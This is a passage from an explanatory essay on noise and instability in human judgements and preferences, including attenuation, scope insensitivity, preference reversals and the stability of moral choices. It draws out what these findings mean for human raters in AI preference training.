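| How much to put into a shared fund | How far the fund multiplies contributions | 65% |
| How much to save | Interest rate | 61% |
| What the government should pay to stop a disease | Number of people affected | 49% |
| What to pay to reduce carbon emissions | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | 42% |
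| How much of a winner's prize to give the loser | Chance that the winner earned it | 35% |
| How much money to share with a stranger | Chance that the money gets lost | 29% |
| What to pay for groceries | Number of packs | 15% |

Eight of the experiments had a correct answer, so Enke and colleagues could check whether people responded too weakly or just differently. People responded too weakly in all eight. In one, participants divided 135 hours of training between two horses, and the best division matched the share of each horse's prize money that they would receive. Even participants who said they were completely certain adjusted their training hours only about two-thirds as much as they should have. People don't notice all of their own noise, so the 33% figure probably understates how much noise weakens responses.

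Differences in how unsure people generally are explain only a small part of the result. When Enke and colleagues replaced each person's uncertainty about each decision with their average uncertainty, the drop shrank from 33% to 8.8%. Much of the pattern therefore comes from the same person finding some decisions harder than others. These differences in difficulty are partly predictable, because median uncertainty was at or near zero at most simple points, such as a wage of zero, and rose as the numbers moved away from them. As uncertainty rose, people's responses weakened, which the model predicts.

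The experiments also help distinguish attenuation from the caution that de Clippel and colleagues found with complex bets. In 26 of the 30 experiments, uncertain people gave higher answers than certain people where answers should have been low, and lower answers where they should have been high. Caution alone would have shifted their answers in the same direction throughout. Only the voting experiment's results looked more like caution.

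Paying people more made little difference. In five experiments, Enke and colleagues raised the stakes tenfold by doubling the largest bonus and paying it to everyone who earned it instead of one person in five. Responses became about 6% stronger, which could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 2% weakening to a 14% strengthening. The original stakes were small, with average earnings of $4.40, so a much larger sum might still matter. Laziness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the attenuation either, because people who spent longer on an experiment showed slightly more of it.

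The weak responses could still reflect what people want, which is quite plausible for a single experiment. Someone who cares little about carbon emissions may respond weakly to the number of tonnes and also feel unsure, having never thought much about it. Enke and colleagues reply that this coincidence would have to recur across savings, work, fairness, forecasting and many other areas, and that preferences can't explain the results of the eight experiments with correct answers. Their reply is convincing for the overall pattern, but it doesn't show how much of the weak response in any particular experiment is noise. A person's doubt about a decision also doesn't prove that the decision was a mistake.

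Enke and colleagues note several limits to their findings. In all but one experiment, they varied a number that should affect people's answers, so the findings say little about why people often respond too strongly to irrelevant things, such as the wording of a question. In the exception, where a perfectly rational person would have ignored the number, uncertainty had no significant effect. They also didn't study cases where a small change moves something into a new category, which may produce an exaggerated response. Finally, each problem was very simple, usually with a single number to consider. This limit matters most for raters of AI answers, who have many features to weigh and may overlook some of them.

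The main result of *Behavioral Attenuation* has survived revision, though its wording has softened. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024) stressed in the first version that responses in tasks with correct answers were "universally smaller than is optimal". In the 2025 summary, they wrote that responses fell "significantly" with uncertainty in 93% of experiments. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2026) keep the 93% in the latest version but drop "significantly". The new wording is more accurate, since only 26 of the 30 results in the 2025 version (87%) were significant.

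### Scope insensitivity

Attenuation offers a new explanation for scope insensitivity, an old puzzle in which people say they would pay little more for a public good even when it would provide much more. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Some read that covering the ponds would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by only 10%.

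The result also mattered in court, because Exxon faced damage claims that relied on surveys of this kind after its 1989 oil spill off Alaska. Exxon funded the bird study and other research that cast doubt on these surveys. Defenders of the method pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who paid attention to these shares would have seen little difference between the three. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed more than 30 surveys and found that people usually did offer more for more of a good. But a difference can be large enough to detect and still far too small, so Desvousges and other critics argued in 2012 that researchers should ask whether the difference is adequate as well as whether there is one.

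People can also be insensitive to the number of lives saved. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. When it killed 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. For the same grant, people seemed to value each saved life much less when more people were at risk. They appear to have judged partly by the share of deaths prevented, not only by the number.

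There are several possible explanations besides noise. People may really value each additional bird less, for instance if they care mainly about the survival of the species. They may be paying for the satisfaction of having helped, as Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed in 1992, and a small good deed can provide much of that satisfaction. Or they may picture a single bird soaked in oil and decide what to pay based on how the image makes them feel. A 2004 study by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich supports this last explanation. People offered more to save four pandas than one when dots represented the animals, but about the same for either number when they saw photographs.

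Some research on feeling and numbers has not held up. In a 2007 experiment, people gave more to help one named child than to help millions of people described by statistics. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated it with about 1,000 people in 2023 and found no difference. Their result is a reason to want more evidence for the explanation based on images, but it doesn't refute that explanation, which concerns the number of victims rather than whether people know a victim's name.

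The disease experiment in the table above allows a rough comparison between these explanations and noise. Participants stated the most that the government should spend to protect between zero and 100,000 people, so their own budgets didn't limit their answers. Enke and colleagues estimate that people who were completely certain would have the government spend about 11 times as much when the number of people rose tenfold, which is close to proportional. At 50% uncertainty the amount would be about 3.5 times as much, and at 100% only 7% more. The bird survey's answers rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in the number of birds, so its respondents answered much like people who were 100% uncertain.

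This makes noise a good candidate, though the comparison has weaknesses. The participants saw a series of different numbers, while each shopper saw only one. The question about uncertainty also used a range of $2,500 on either side of every answer, which is wide for one patient and very narrow for 100,000.

The experiment on carbon emissions, in which people chose between real money and real reductions, suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. People who reported no uncertainty valued a one-tonne reduction at about $5 and a five-tonne reduction at about $10. At 50% uncertainty, the figures were about $5.50 and $8.50. Uncertainty weakened the response, but even people who reported none would pay only twice as much for five times the reduction. Either they didn't notice the noise in their own judgments, or one of the other explanations also applies.

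### Evaluability

In his 1996 evaluability hypothesis, Hsee proposed that a feature is hard to evaluate when people don't know its usual range or what would count as a good value. For example, someone who reads that a measure will save 20,000 birds has nothing to compare the number with. Such a feature has little influence when people see one option alone (separate evaluation) and more when they see two options side by side (joint evaluation).

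Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. Those who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. A torn cover is obviously a fault, but few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot. In the cognitive-noise model, people who see only one dictionary get such a noisy signal from the number of entries that they give it almost no weight.

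In another experiment, published in 1998, Hsee offered one group a set of 24 dishes in good condition. He offered a second group the same 24 dishes plus seven more good ones and nine broken ones. The first group would pay about $33 and the second about $23. People who saw both sets would pay slightly more for the larger one. In 2023 Andrew Vonasch, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated this and two of Hsee's other experiments with about 400 people, and largely confirmed the results.

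Evaluability also affects how people value lives. Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate their support for buying airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. People told that it would save 150 lives gave an average rating of 10.4, while those told that it would save 98% of 150 lives gave 13.6. The second group supported a slightly smaller benefit more strongly, presumably because they could tell that 98% is close to the maximum.

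If people respond weakly because they lack comparisons, giving them some should help. Enke and colleagues tested this with about 100 people in each version of two experiments. Before making their real decisions, some participants said what they would do if the changing number were very small or very large, and they saw those answers again later. They then responded more strongly in the horse-training task, as they should, but did not improve significantly in the savings task.

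Raters in preference training usually see two answers side by side, which should help them judge features that are hard to assess in a single answer, such as the number of sources cited. But users generally see one answer at a time, so the comparison can draw a rater's attention to a difference that no user would notice or care about. This kind of joint evaluation is the better guide when a feature matters whether or not anyone notices it, as the number of lives saved does, but it is a worse guide to how much someone will enjoy an answer they read on its own.

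### Noise in altruistic choices

The experiments on lives and emissions involve concern for others, but they don't show whether people are unsure about the numbers or about how much they care. Witzig designed an experiment to separate the two. Each of 300 students in Germany made 240 choices between taking one amount of money for themselves and giving another to a fellow participant, and Witzig carried out one of the choices at the end. Half of the students saw plain amounts, such as €4.66, while the other half saw the same amounts split into two numbers they had to add, such as €3.52 + €1.14.

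Students who had to add up the amounts responded less strongly to them than students who saw plain amounts. When the payment for themselves was zero, 3.2% of the addition group chose it, compared with 1.0% of the plain group. When it was larger than the other person's payment, 95.5% chose it, compared with 98.4%. The addition group was also slightly more generous overall, choosing their own payment 42.9% of the time, compared with 45.2%. Taken at face value, these choices imply that students valued a euro for the other person at about 47 cents of their own money in the plain group and 53 cents in the addition group.

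Adding up numbers is unlikely to have made the students kinder, so Witzig gave them the same numbers again in a task where nobody else stood to gain. They had to say whether a number A, previously their own payment, was larger than half of a number B, previously the other person's payment. Having to add lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 92.3% and made students choose A less often, 35.1% of the time instead of 38.8%. The extra generosity therefore probably came from how the students perceived the numbers. When the amounts were hard to read, they seem to have relied on their expectation that their own payment was the smaller one, as it usually was.

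The experiment shows that the way a question displays its numbers can move an estimate of how much people care about others by about a tenth. The default here favoured the other person, but in Witzig's model a different default would have made the same students look more selfish, so the experiment doesn't show that hard decisions generally bring out people's kindness or their selfishness.

There was also some sign of noise in the altruism itself. Students were less consistent in the altruistic choices than in the number task, even though the numbers were the same. Witzig fitted one model to both tasks, with a separate source of noise for how much each student cared about the other person. This noise was larger than the noise in the numbers, and the model explained the altruistic choices considerably worse without it. One interpretation is that people have a fairly stable concern for others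 but sense its strength imprecisely. But the model assumes that each student's concern is fixed, so its noise estimate would also include any real change in that concern during the session, or a deliberate decision to be generous only some of the time.

The three experiments on fairness and generosity in the table found effects in the same direction, though the result for sharing money with a stranger was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Enke and colleagues note that such decisions are hard partly because people have moral concerns. A completely selfish person would always give a stranger nothing, so the decision would be easy. Someone who cares about the stranger has to work out how much to give when there is a 25% chance the money will be lost, and how much less to give when the chance is 50%.

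In all of these experiments, people had to turn a moral concern into an amount of money or a choice between two amounts, and the results are good evidence that noise enters at that step. They are much weaker evidence about moral questions that come without numbers, such as how much the suffering of animals matters compared with that of people. In the full cognitive-noise model, people could also have a default moral weight, such as counting everyone equally, and drift towards it when they are unsure. Witzig left this possibility out of the estimates because it is very hard to distinguish a person's default concern for others from their true concern by looking at their choices alone.

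## Whether people give the same judgement twice

If people's judgements contain random error, the same person should sometimes answer the same question differently. Researchers can look for this by repeating questions. They don't need to know the right answer, so the method works for moral questions too, and they don't have to rely on people's own sense of how unsure they are.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

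In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: child dependants, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, past drinking, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney.

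Participants came back for up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and judged 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and the patients' positions so that people wouldn't recognise these pairs. In one of the easiest, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, but B did better on the other seven features. In one of the hardest, each patient did better on four features. A had waited longer, would work more hours, had a normal weight and had no criminal record. B had more children, would gain more years of life, didn't drink and was less likely to reject the kidney.

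Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The analysis covers only these 404. They were probably more careful than the people who dropped out, so the public as a whole may be less consistent than the results suggest.

For each person and each repeated pair, the researchers calculated

response stability = times the person gave their most common answer / times they saw the pair.

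Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%. On average, 6–20% of answers differed from the person's most common one, depending on the pair, and people changed their answers more often when the trade-offs were harder. This measure slightly overstates the stability of inconsistent people, because even random answers usually favour one patient by chance. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score 66% on average after six answers and 62% after ten.

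Keswani and colleagues also used each person's answers to the other pairs to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, and used those weights to estimate how close a call each repeated pair was for them. People were less stable on close calls. People who used more features were also less stable, and so, to a smaller extent, were people who took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the changes are not just "random noise". But under the noisy-choice formula, random error flips close calls most often, so noise would also produce the link with difficulty.

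*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) reports two earlier studies with similar results. The studies had 19 and 52 participants, who answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, people gave their most common answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, and 86–88% of the time on controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

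The larger study also makes some simple explanations for the changed answers unlikely. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so few of the changes were accidental. Haste doesn't explain them either, because on controversial pairs people took longer over their unusual answers (a median of 8 seconds) than over their usual ones (6 seconds). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain them, because in one uncontroversial pair the patients differed on all five features in the study, as they did in the controversial pairs, yet stability was 99%. How nearly the differences balanced out for the person judging seemed to matter more.

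Repeating a question can also show whether a group is split because people are undecided or because they disagree with each other. For one controversial pair, 53% of answers favoured patient A and 47% favoured patient B. Response stability would have been about 60% if everyone had been guessing, but it was 86%, so most of the split came from lasting differences between people.

People judging AI outputs can also agree with their own earlier judgements but not with each other's. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair much later in reverse order. But the correlation between different people's ratings of overall similarity was only 0.47. Rating similarity may be easier than deciding which answer is better. People who had to decide which was better, in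 *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, were much less consistent.

### Working out the noise

Suppose a person picks A with probability p each time, regardless of what they said before. Their two answers differ if they pick A and then B, or B and then A:

P(two answers differ) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

If a person's two answers to the same question differ 10% of the time, the probability p that they choose their usual option, A, is about 0.95. They depart from A only 5% of the time, but either answer can be the one that departs, so the answers differ about twice as often. In the noisy-choice formula, a p of 0.95 means that β times the difference in value is about 2.9. When p is 0.5, the two answers differ half the time.

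The 6–20% in the kidney study is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one, so it estimates 1 − p, not the rate at which two answers disagree. If everyone had the same p, two answers to the same pair would differ about 11% of the time if 1 − p were 6%, and about 32% of the time if it were 20%.

With enough repetitions, researchers can see how p changes as one option improves. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize that varied in size. One participant never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, the acceptance rate rose steadily from 7% to 93%. The participant clearly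 cared about the size of the prize, but a single answer in the middle of the range would have been little help in predicting their next one.

An average rate of disagreement can hide large differences between people. A 10% rate could mean that everyone changes their answer occasionally, or that one person in five tosses a coin each time and the other four never change their minds. In the smaller kidney study, between 15 and 23 people always gave the same answer on each controversial pair, while three or four had a stability below 60%.

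The calculation assumes that people answer afresh each time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, they look less noisy than they are. It also misses errors that people repeat, such as those of a rater who always stops reading halfway through. Response stability differs from the reliability of a test that ranks people, which can be low even when everyone answers consistently.

Finally, p may change because the person has changed their mind. Answers given a week apart should then differ more often than answers given a few minutes apart, which should not happen if p is constant. The kidney study repeated pairs both within and between sessions, so its data allow this comparison.

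### Noise or a new rule

Keswani and colleagues looked for changes of mind in a different way. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in a session, as an estimate of the rule the person was using. They then compared the predictions of models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

model stability = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

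If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures, so "stable" here means more stable than the typical participant:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted rule | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
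| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple rule and simplified it further |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a more complex rule and simplified it |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and shifted weight between them |

The 196 people with stable answers relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and looking for an easier way to decide, or working out what they cared about. An AI developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show which happened.

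The 153 people in the last row may only appear to have kept changing their rule. Sixty answers are few for estimating the weights of eight features, and if someone applies one rule throughout but makes random errors, the fitted weights will still move from session to session. These people answered faster than the 55 whose rule was stable, which is consistent with some of the larger group's answers being careless.

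Boerstler and colleagues applied a fixed rule, without errors, to the pairs their participants had seen, then fitted models to the resulting answers. Models from different sessions matched on 88–89% of possible pairs, so fitting a model to so few answers creates some disagreement by itself. Models fitted to the same real person's answers in different sessions matched on only 80–81%. Because the artificial rule was applied without errors, the remaining gap could come from people changing their rule or from people applying a steady rule with errors.

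Models of different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person from different sessions. This small gap probably understates how consistent people are, because the same-person comparison used models fitted to single sessions. Those models were less precise than the ones used to compare different people, which were fitted to all of each person's sessions.

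Interviews provide more direct evidence that some people change their minds. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain how they would allocate kidneys. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of their judgements. Some also said they ignored some patient features to make the decision manageable. Explaining a choice to an interviewer may make people reconsider it, so such changes could be rarer in a survey where people only click on a patient.

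### Training models on unstable answers

Unstable answers are harder to predict. In the larger kidney study, small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With GPT-2, a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was only 5 points, but the model made more errors for every group. For people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on a single session also tended to get worse as those people answered more questions, a trend that was clear for three of the four sessions used for training.

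Some of a model's prediction errors are unavoidable. If someone picks patient A over patient B 80% of the time, the best possible model would predict A every time and still be wrong about 20% of their answers. A high error rate therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the wrong values. A better test would ask people about the same pair several times and compare the model's prediction with each person's most common answer, which contains less random error than a single answer.

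If developers left out the pairs on which people are least stable, they would lose useful information. Easy pairs show that people prefer a patient who is better in almost every way, but a developer needs close pairs to learn how many extra years of life would make up for a criminal record. Asking about the close pairs several times would keep that information and reduce the noise, though it wouldn't settle which answer should count if the person has changed their mind.

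### Preference reversals

People can also contradict themselves when a researcher asks about the same options in a different way. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- **The safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **The riskier bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

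The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers depend on how much a student values the bets, the student should set a higher price on the bet they chose.

Students' choices between two bets often disagreed with the prices they put on them. They chose the safer bet in 51% of cases but gave it the higher price in only 12%. In 42.5% of cases, they chose the safer bet and put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal occurred in only 3%. Random slips that were equally likely in both directions would have made these two figures similar. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed them.

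Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation for the pattern is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the chance of losing, but not by enough. This inflates the price of a bet with a large prize. Choosing between two bets has no such natural starting point. In the first experiment, students priced the riskier bets $3.56 above their average payoff and the safer ones 7 cents below.

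A second experiment supports this account. Across 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible win affected only the prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only the choices. Students in this experiment said what they would pay for a bet instead of what they would sell it for, which led to lower prices and fewer reversals. Reversals in the predicted direction fell to 27% of cases, while those in the opposite direction rose to 13%.

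A third experiment used real money. The researchers reminded 14 students of their earlier answers and urged them to think carefully before making a final decision. The students still reversed their preferences in the predicted direction in 32% of cases, and in the opposite direction in 5%. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including on bets that lose money on average.

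### Constructed preferences

Many psychologists concluded from such results that people often have no ready-made preference to report, and construct one when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, people think more about dollars when asked for a price, and more about the chance of winning when asked to choose. The idea also fits the finding that people valued the dictionaries differently depending on whether they saw one or both. If the strongest version of this view is right, a person has no true ranking of two bets for more careful questioning to uncover.

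A milder version is that people do have preferences, but some ways of asking distort them. Loomes and Pogrebna found evidence for this by having people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sure sums, then inferring the bet's value from those choices instead of asking for a price. For example, if someone takes the bet half the time when the alternative is $5, it is worth about $5 to them. Most reversals disappeared with these inferred values, but the same people showed the usual strong pattern when they stated prices directly.

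People's individual choices were noisy but mostly consistent with one another. Their stated prices also followed a regular pattern, but a different one. This makes it hard to argue that people invent a new preference every time, at least for simple bets. It is also hard to attribute the reversals to random error alone, because the same people's prices differed systematically from their choices.

### Noise that looks like a reversal

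O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that the usual test for preference reversals can find them where there are none. Researchers normally compare the share of people who choose the safer option with the share who put a higher price on it. If the shares differ, they conclude that people's preferences have changed or that one of the methods is biased. But the shares can differ even when preferences stay the same, if one method is noisier than the other.

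For example, suppose a lottery is worth $16 to everyone, and they can have $14 for certain instead. Whether people choose between the two or put a price on the lottery, they act on $16 plus or minus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4 for choices and $2 for prices, people will take the sure $14 in 31% of choices but price the lottery below $14 only 16% of the time. The larger errors in choices move the share closer to 50%, which makes people seem more cautious when choosing, even though the lottery is worth the same to them in both tasks.

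With stable preferences, the two shares can differ, but they must fall on the same side of 50% if errors and preferences are symmetric and unrelated to each other. O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. The usual test would reject stable preferences in 67% of the earlier experiments and 55% of the newer ones, while the new test rejected them in only 20% and 12%. Assuming only that the errors are symmetric, the figures fall to 3% and zero.

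These results show that most of the experiments are compatible with stable preferences, but they are weak evidence that preferences are stable. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment would pass the test when its six pairs are combined, because the 51% of choices for the safer bet is too close to 50% to count as being on the other side. But stable preferences could explain those results only if the students' choices were so noisy that they were almost coin tosses. That is hard to believe, since 65% of the students never described a preference as "slight".

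The newer experiments allow a more sensitive test because the same people made choices and stated values. Some people stated a value for the riskier option that was below average and about equal to what the safer option offered. Some of them probably understated its value by mistake. If preferences were stable, this group should therefore have chosen the riskier option more than half the time, but it chose the safer one 55% of the time.

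O'Donoghue and colleagues then divided these experiments into 84 groupings, each built around a single valuation question, and estimated people's average preference once from their choices and once from their valuations. The two estimates differed significantly in 65 groupings (77%) by one estimation method and in 69 (82%) by another. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of groupings by the first method and 48% by the second, so the difference had no consistent direction overall. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, and less cautious when the lottery had three outcomes. When people compared two lotteries, neither choices nor valuations were consistently more cautious.

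This is better evidence against stable preferences than the older comparison of shares, but it depends on stronger assumptions. The estimates assume that preferences and errors both follow a bell curve, but the stated values were noticeably lopsided. The test could therefore reject stable preferences even if people have them, either because the bell-curve assumption is wrong or because people's errors are biased, which the test assumes they are not. In the cognitive-noise model, for example, asking for a price could suggest a different default than offering a choice, so the same underlying value would produce different answers.

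The estimates also suggest that choices were about twice as variable as valuations. Preference training relies on choices, but this finding doesn't mean that developers should replace them with scores, because less noisy answers can still be biased. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of answer from the same people. Raters of AI outputs, for example, would compare some pairs of answers and score the same answers separately, repeating some of each task. The repeats would show how much of the difference between a rater's scores and choices could be due to random error.

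## Instruments for measuring how hard a choice is

To measure how hard a choice is for someone, researchers may repeat the question, ask how sure the person is, time the answer, look for contradictions among the person's choices, set puzzles with known answers, or offer the person money to switch. These methods rest on different assumptions and sometimes give opposite results about which of two choices is harder.

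### Repeated choices

Researchers can repeat a question and record how often people give the same answer. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people repeated a choice between two options they had already valued almost equally, and chose the same one 70.8% of the time. In similar studies, people commonly change up to a third of their choices.

A researcher who uses these changes to measure difficulty assumes that people answer afresh, that their values stay the same, and that inconsistent choices are hard. The last assumption is wrong for a shopper facing two identical tins of soup, who may take either tin but finds the choice easy and can't get it wrong. Conversely, a hard question will look easy if people make the same mistake every time.

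### Stated confidence

Asking people how sure they are is quicker than having them repeat the choice, because it takes only one extra question. When people choose between two options, researchers often ask for the percentage chance that the chosen one is better, so someone who is guessing should say 50%. The answer measures difficulty only if people understand the question, know how reliable their own judgement is, and report it honestly.

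*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) cites mixed evidence on whether people know how likely they are to be right. In a 2016 laboratory study, people's reports tracked a statistical measure of confidence fairly well. But psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Their confidence varies less than their accuracy, so a researcher who relies on it will underestimate how much harder the hard questions are. Most studies don't pay people for accurate reports, and theoretical work suggests it is difficult to design payments under which people earn the most by reporting honestly.

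### Response time

People usually take longer over close calls, but a quick answer can mean either that the choice was easy or that the person didn't try. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, offers a way to separate these explanations. It treats a decision as a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. In the notation of *Time will tell* (2018), the tally Z changes from moment to moment by

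dZ = μ dt + σ dW.

The drift, μ, is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the better option, and σ dW is random noise. The person chooses the better option if the tally reaches an upper boundary, B, before a lower one, −B, and the worse option otherwise. A high drift means the evidence is strong, and a high boundary means the person is cautious and waits for more evidence before choosing.

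With σ set to 1, the chance P of choosing the better option and the average decision time T are

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μB))

T = (B / μ) × (2P − 1).

Halving the drift lowers accuracy by exactly as much as halving the boundary, but the effects on time are opposite:

| | Drift μ | Boundary B | Accuracy P | Average time T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Weak evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
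| Low caution | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |

A researcher who sees only accuracy can calculate μ × B, which is 0.5 for both weak evidence and low caution. Time distinguishes the two cases, because dividing 2P − 1 by T gives μ / B, which is 0.5 with weak evidence and 2 with low caution. The researcher can then use the product and the ratio to solve for μ and B. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) calls (2P − 1) / T the speed-accuracy ratio and uses it to estimate preferences in a wide range of models. The method can also use data from experiments that weren't about response time, because their time stamps are often still available.

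Matters of taste have no correct answer, so P becomes the chance that people pick the option they value more. Researchers often assume that the drift is proportional to the difference in value. Fast choices then indicate strong preferences, an idea that *ResponseRank* (2025) applies to training AI. Under this assumption, the formula for P is the noisy-choice formula with β = 2kB, where k is the drift per point of difference in value. A low β can therefore come from poor evidence or from haste, and we can't tell which from choices alone.

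The formulas also assume that the boundaries stay fixed during a decision. If they do, and the drift is constant, a person's wrong answers should take as long on average as their right ones. But people in the kidney studies took longer over their unusual answers to controversial pairs than over their usual ones. One explanation is that the data mix easier and harder cases, and people both slow down and change their answers more often on the harder ones. Another is that people need less evidence to decide as time passes.

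*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) shows why lowering the boundaries can be sensible. Someone who still can't decide after a long time has learned that the options are probably close in value, so further thought is worth less. Quick decisions are better on average than slow ones when boundaries fall over time, and worse when they rise. But almost any pattern of boundaries can be the best one, depending on how much a person loses by taking longer, so the pattern alone can't show whether people manage their time well.

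For long texts, a more basic problem is that people spend most of the response time reading, so a slow reader with an easy choice can take as long as a fast reader with a hard one. Researchers could start timing when the person finishes reading, but many raters seem to decide before then. The model is much better suited to choices between two snacks, which people can take in at a glance.

### Contradictions between choices

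Economists have another test, which compares different choices instead of repeated ones. Suppose meat costs $5 a kilogram and vegetables cost $4. A shopper spends $46 on 6 kilograms of meat and 4 of vegetables. The reverse basket, with 4 kilograms of meat and 6 of vegetables, would have cost only $44, so the shopper apparently prefers the basket with more meat. The next month the prices swap, and the shopper spends $46 on the basket with more vegetables, although the one with more meat would have cost $44. If the shopper's tastes haven't changed and the shopper always prefers more food to less, these choices contradict each other.

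The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the person chose it when they could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such choices links the two. A person violates GARP if they choose the less preferred basket when the preferred one would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function can explain them all. A utility function here is a rule that scores every basket and gives more food a higher score.

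A single small slip is enough to fail the test, so researchers also measure how badly people fail. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) describes the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) as arguably the most common measure. It is the largest number e, up to 1, for which some utility function satisfies

utility of the chosen basket ≥ utility of any basket costing up to e × the amount spent.

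For the shopper, e is 44/46, or 0.96. This means some consistent set of tastes ranks each chosen basket above every basket that was more than about 4% cheaper. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that e can equal 1 even when choices fail GARP, if a comparison involves baskets that cost exactly the same.

Another measure, the Houtman–Maks index, is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the person's inconsistent choices. A trader could buy each of the shopper's two baskets in the month when it costs $44 and sell it to the shopper in the other month for $46, making $4 on sales of $92.

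In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated these scores for 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China, once from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases and once from an experiment in which they made 22 investment choices. In each choice, people divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, 0.95 in the supermarket and 0.94 in the experiment. But the correlation between people's consistency in the two settings was close to zero on all four indices tested.

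People can also get a high score without responding to prices. To test for this, Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending pattern across their budgets 10,000 times and checked whether the real score beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones. It did for 77% of people in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket, so many shoppers could have got their high scores this way.

Choices can be consistent without any thought. Someone who always puts 50 tokens in each account, without looking at the exchange rates, satisfies GARP every time. A supermarket shopper, on the other hand, may look inconsistent because the season changed or guests came to dinner. The test detects contradictions only if tastes stay the same, and it can't detect a mistake that someone makes consistently.

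People who rate AI answers don't face a budget or prices, so the nearest equivalent test is to look for cycles, in which a rater prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This test has the same limits. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer will never produce a cycle.

### Puzzles with known answers

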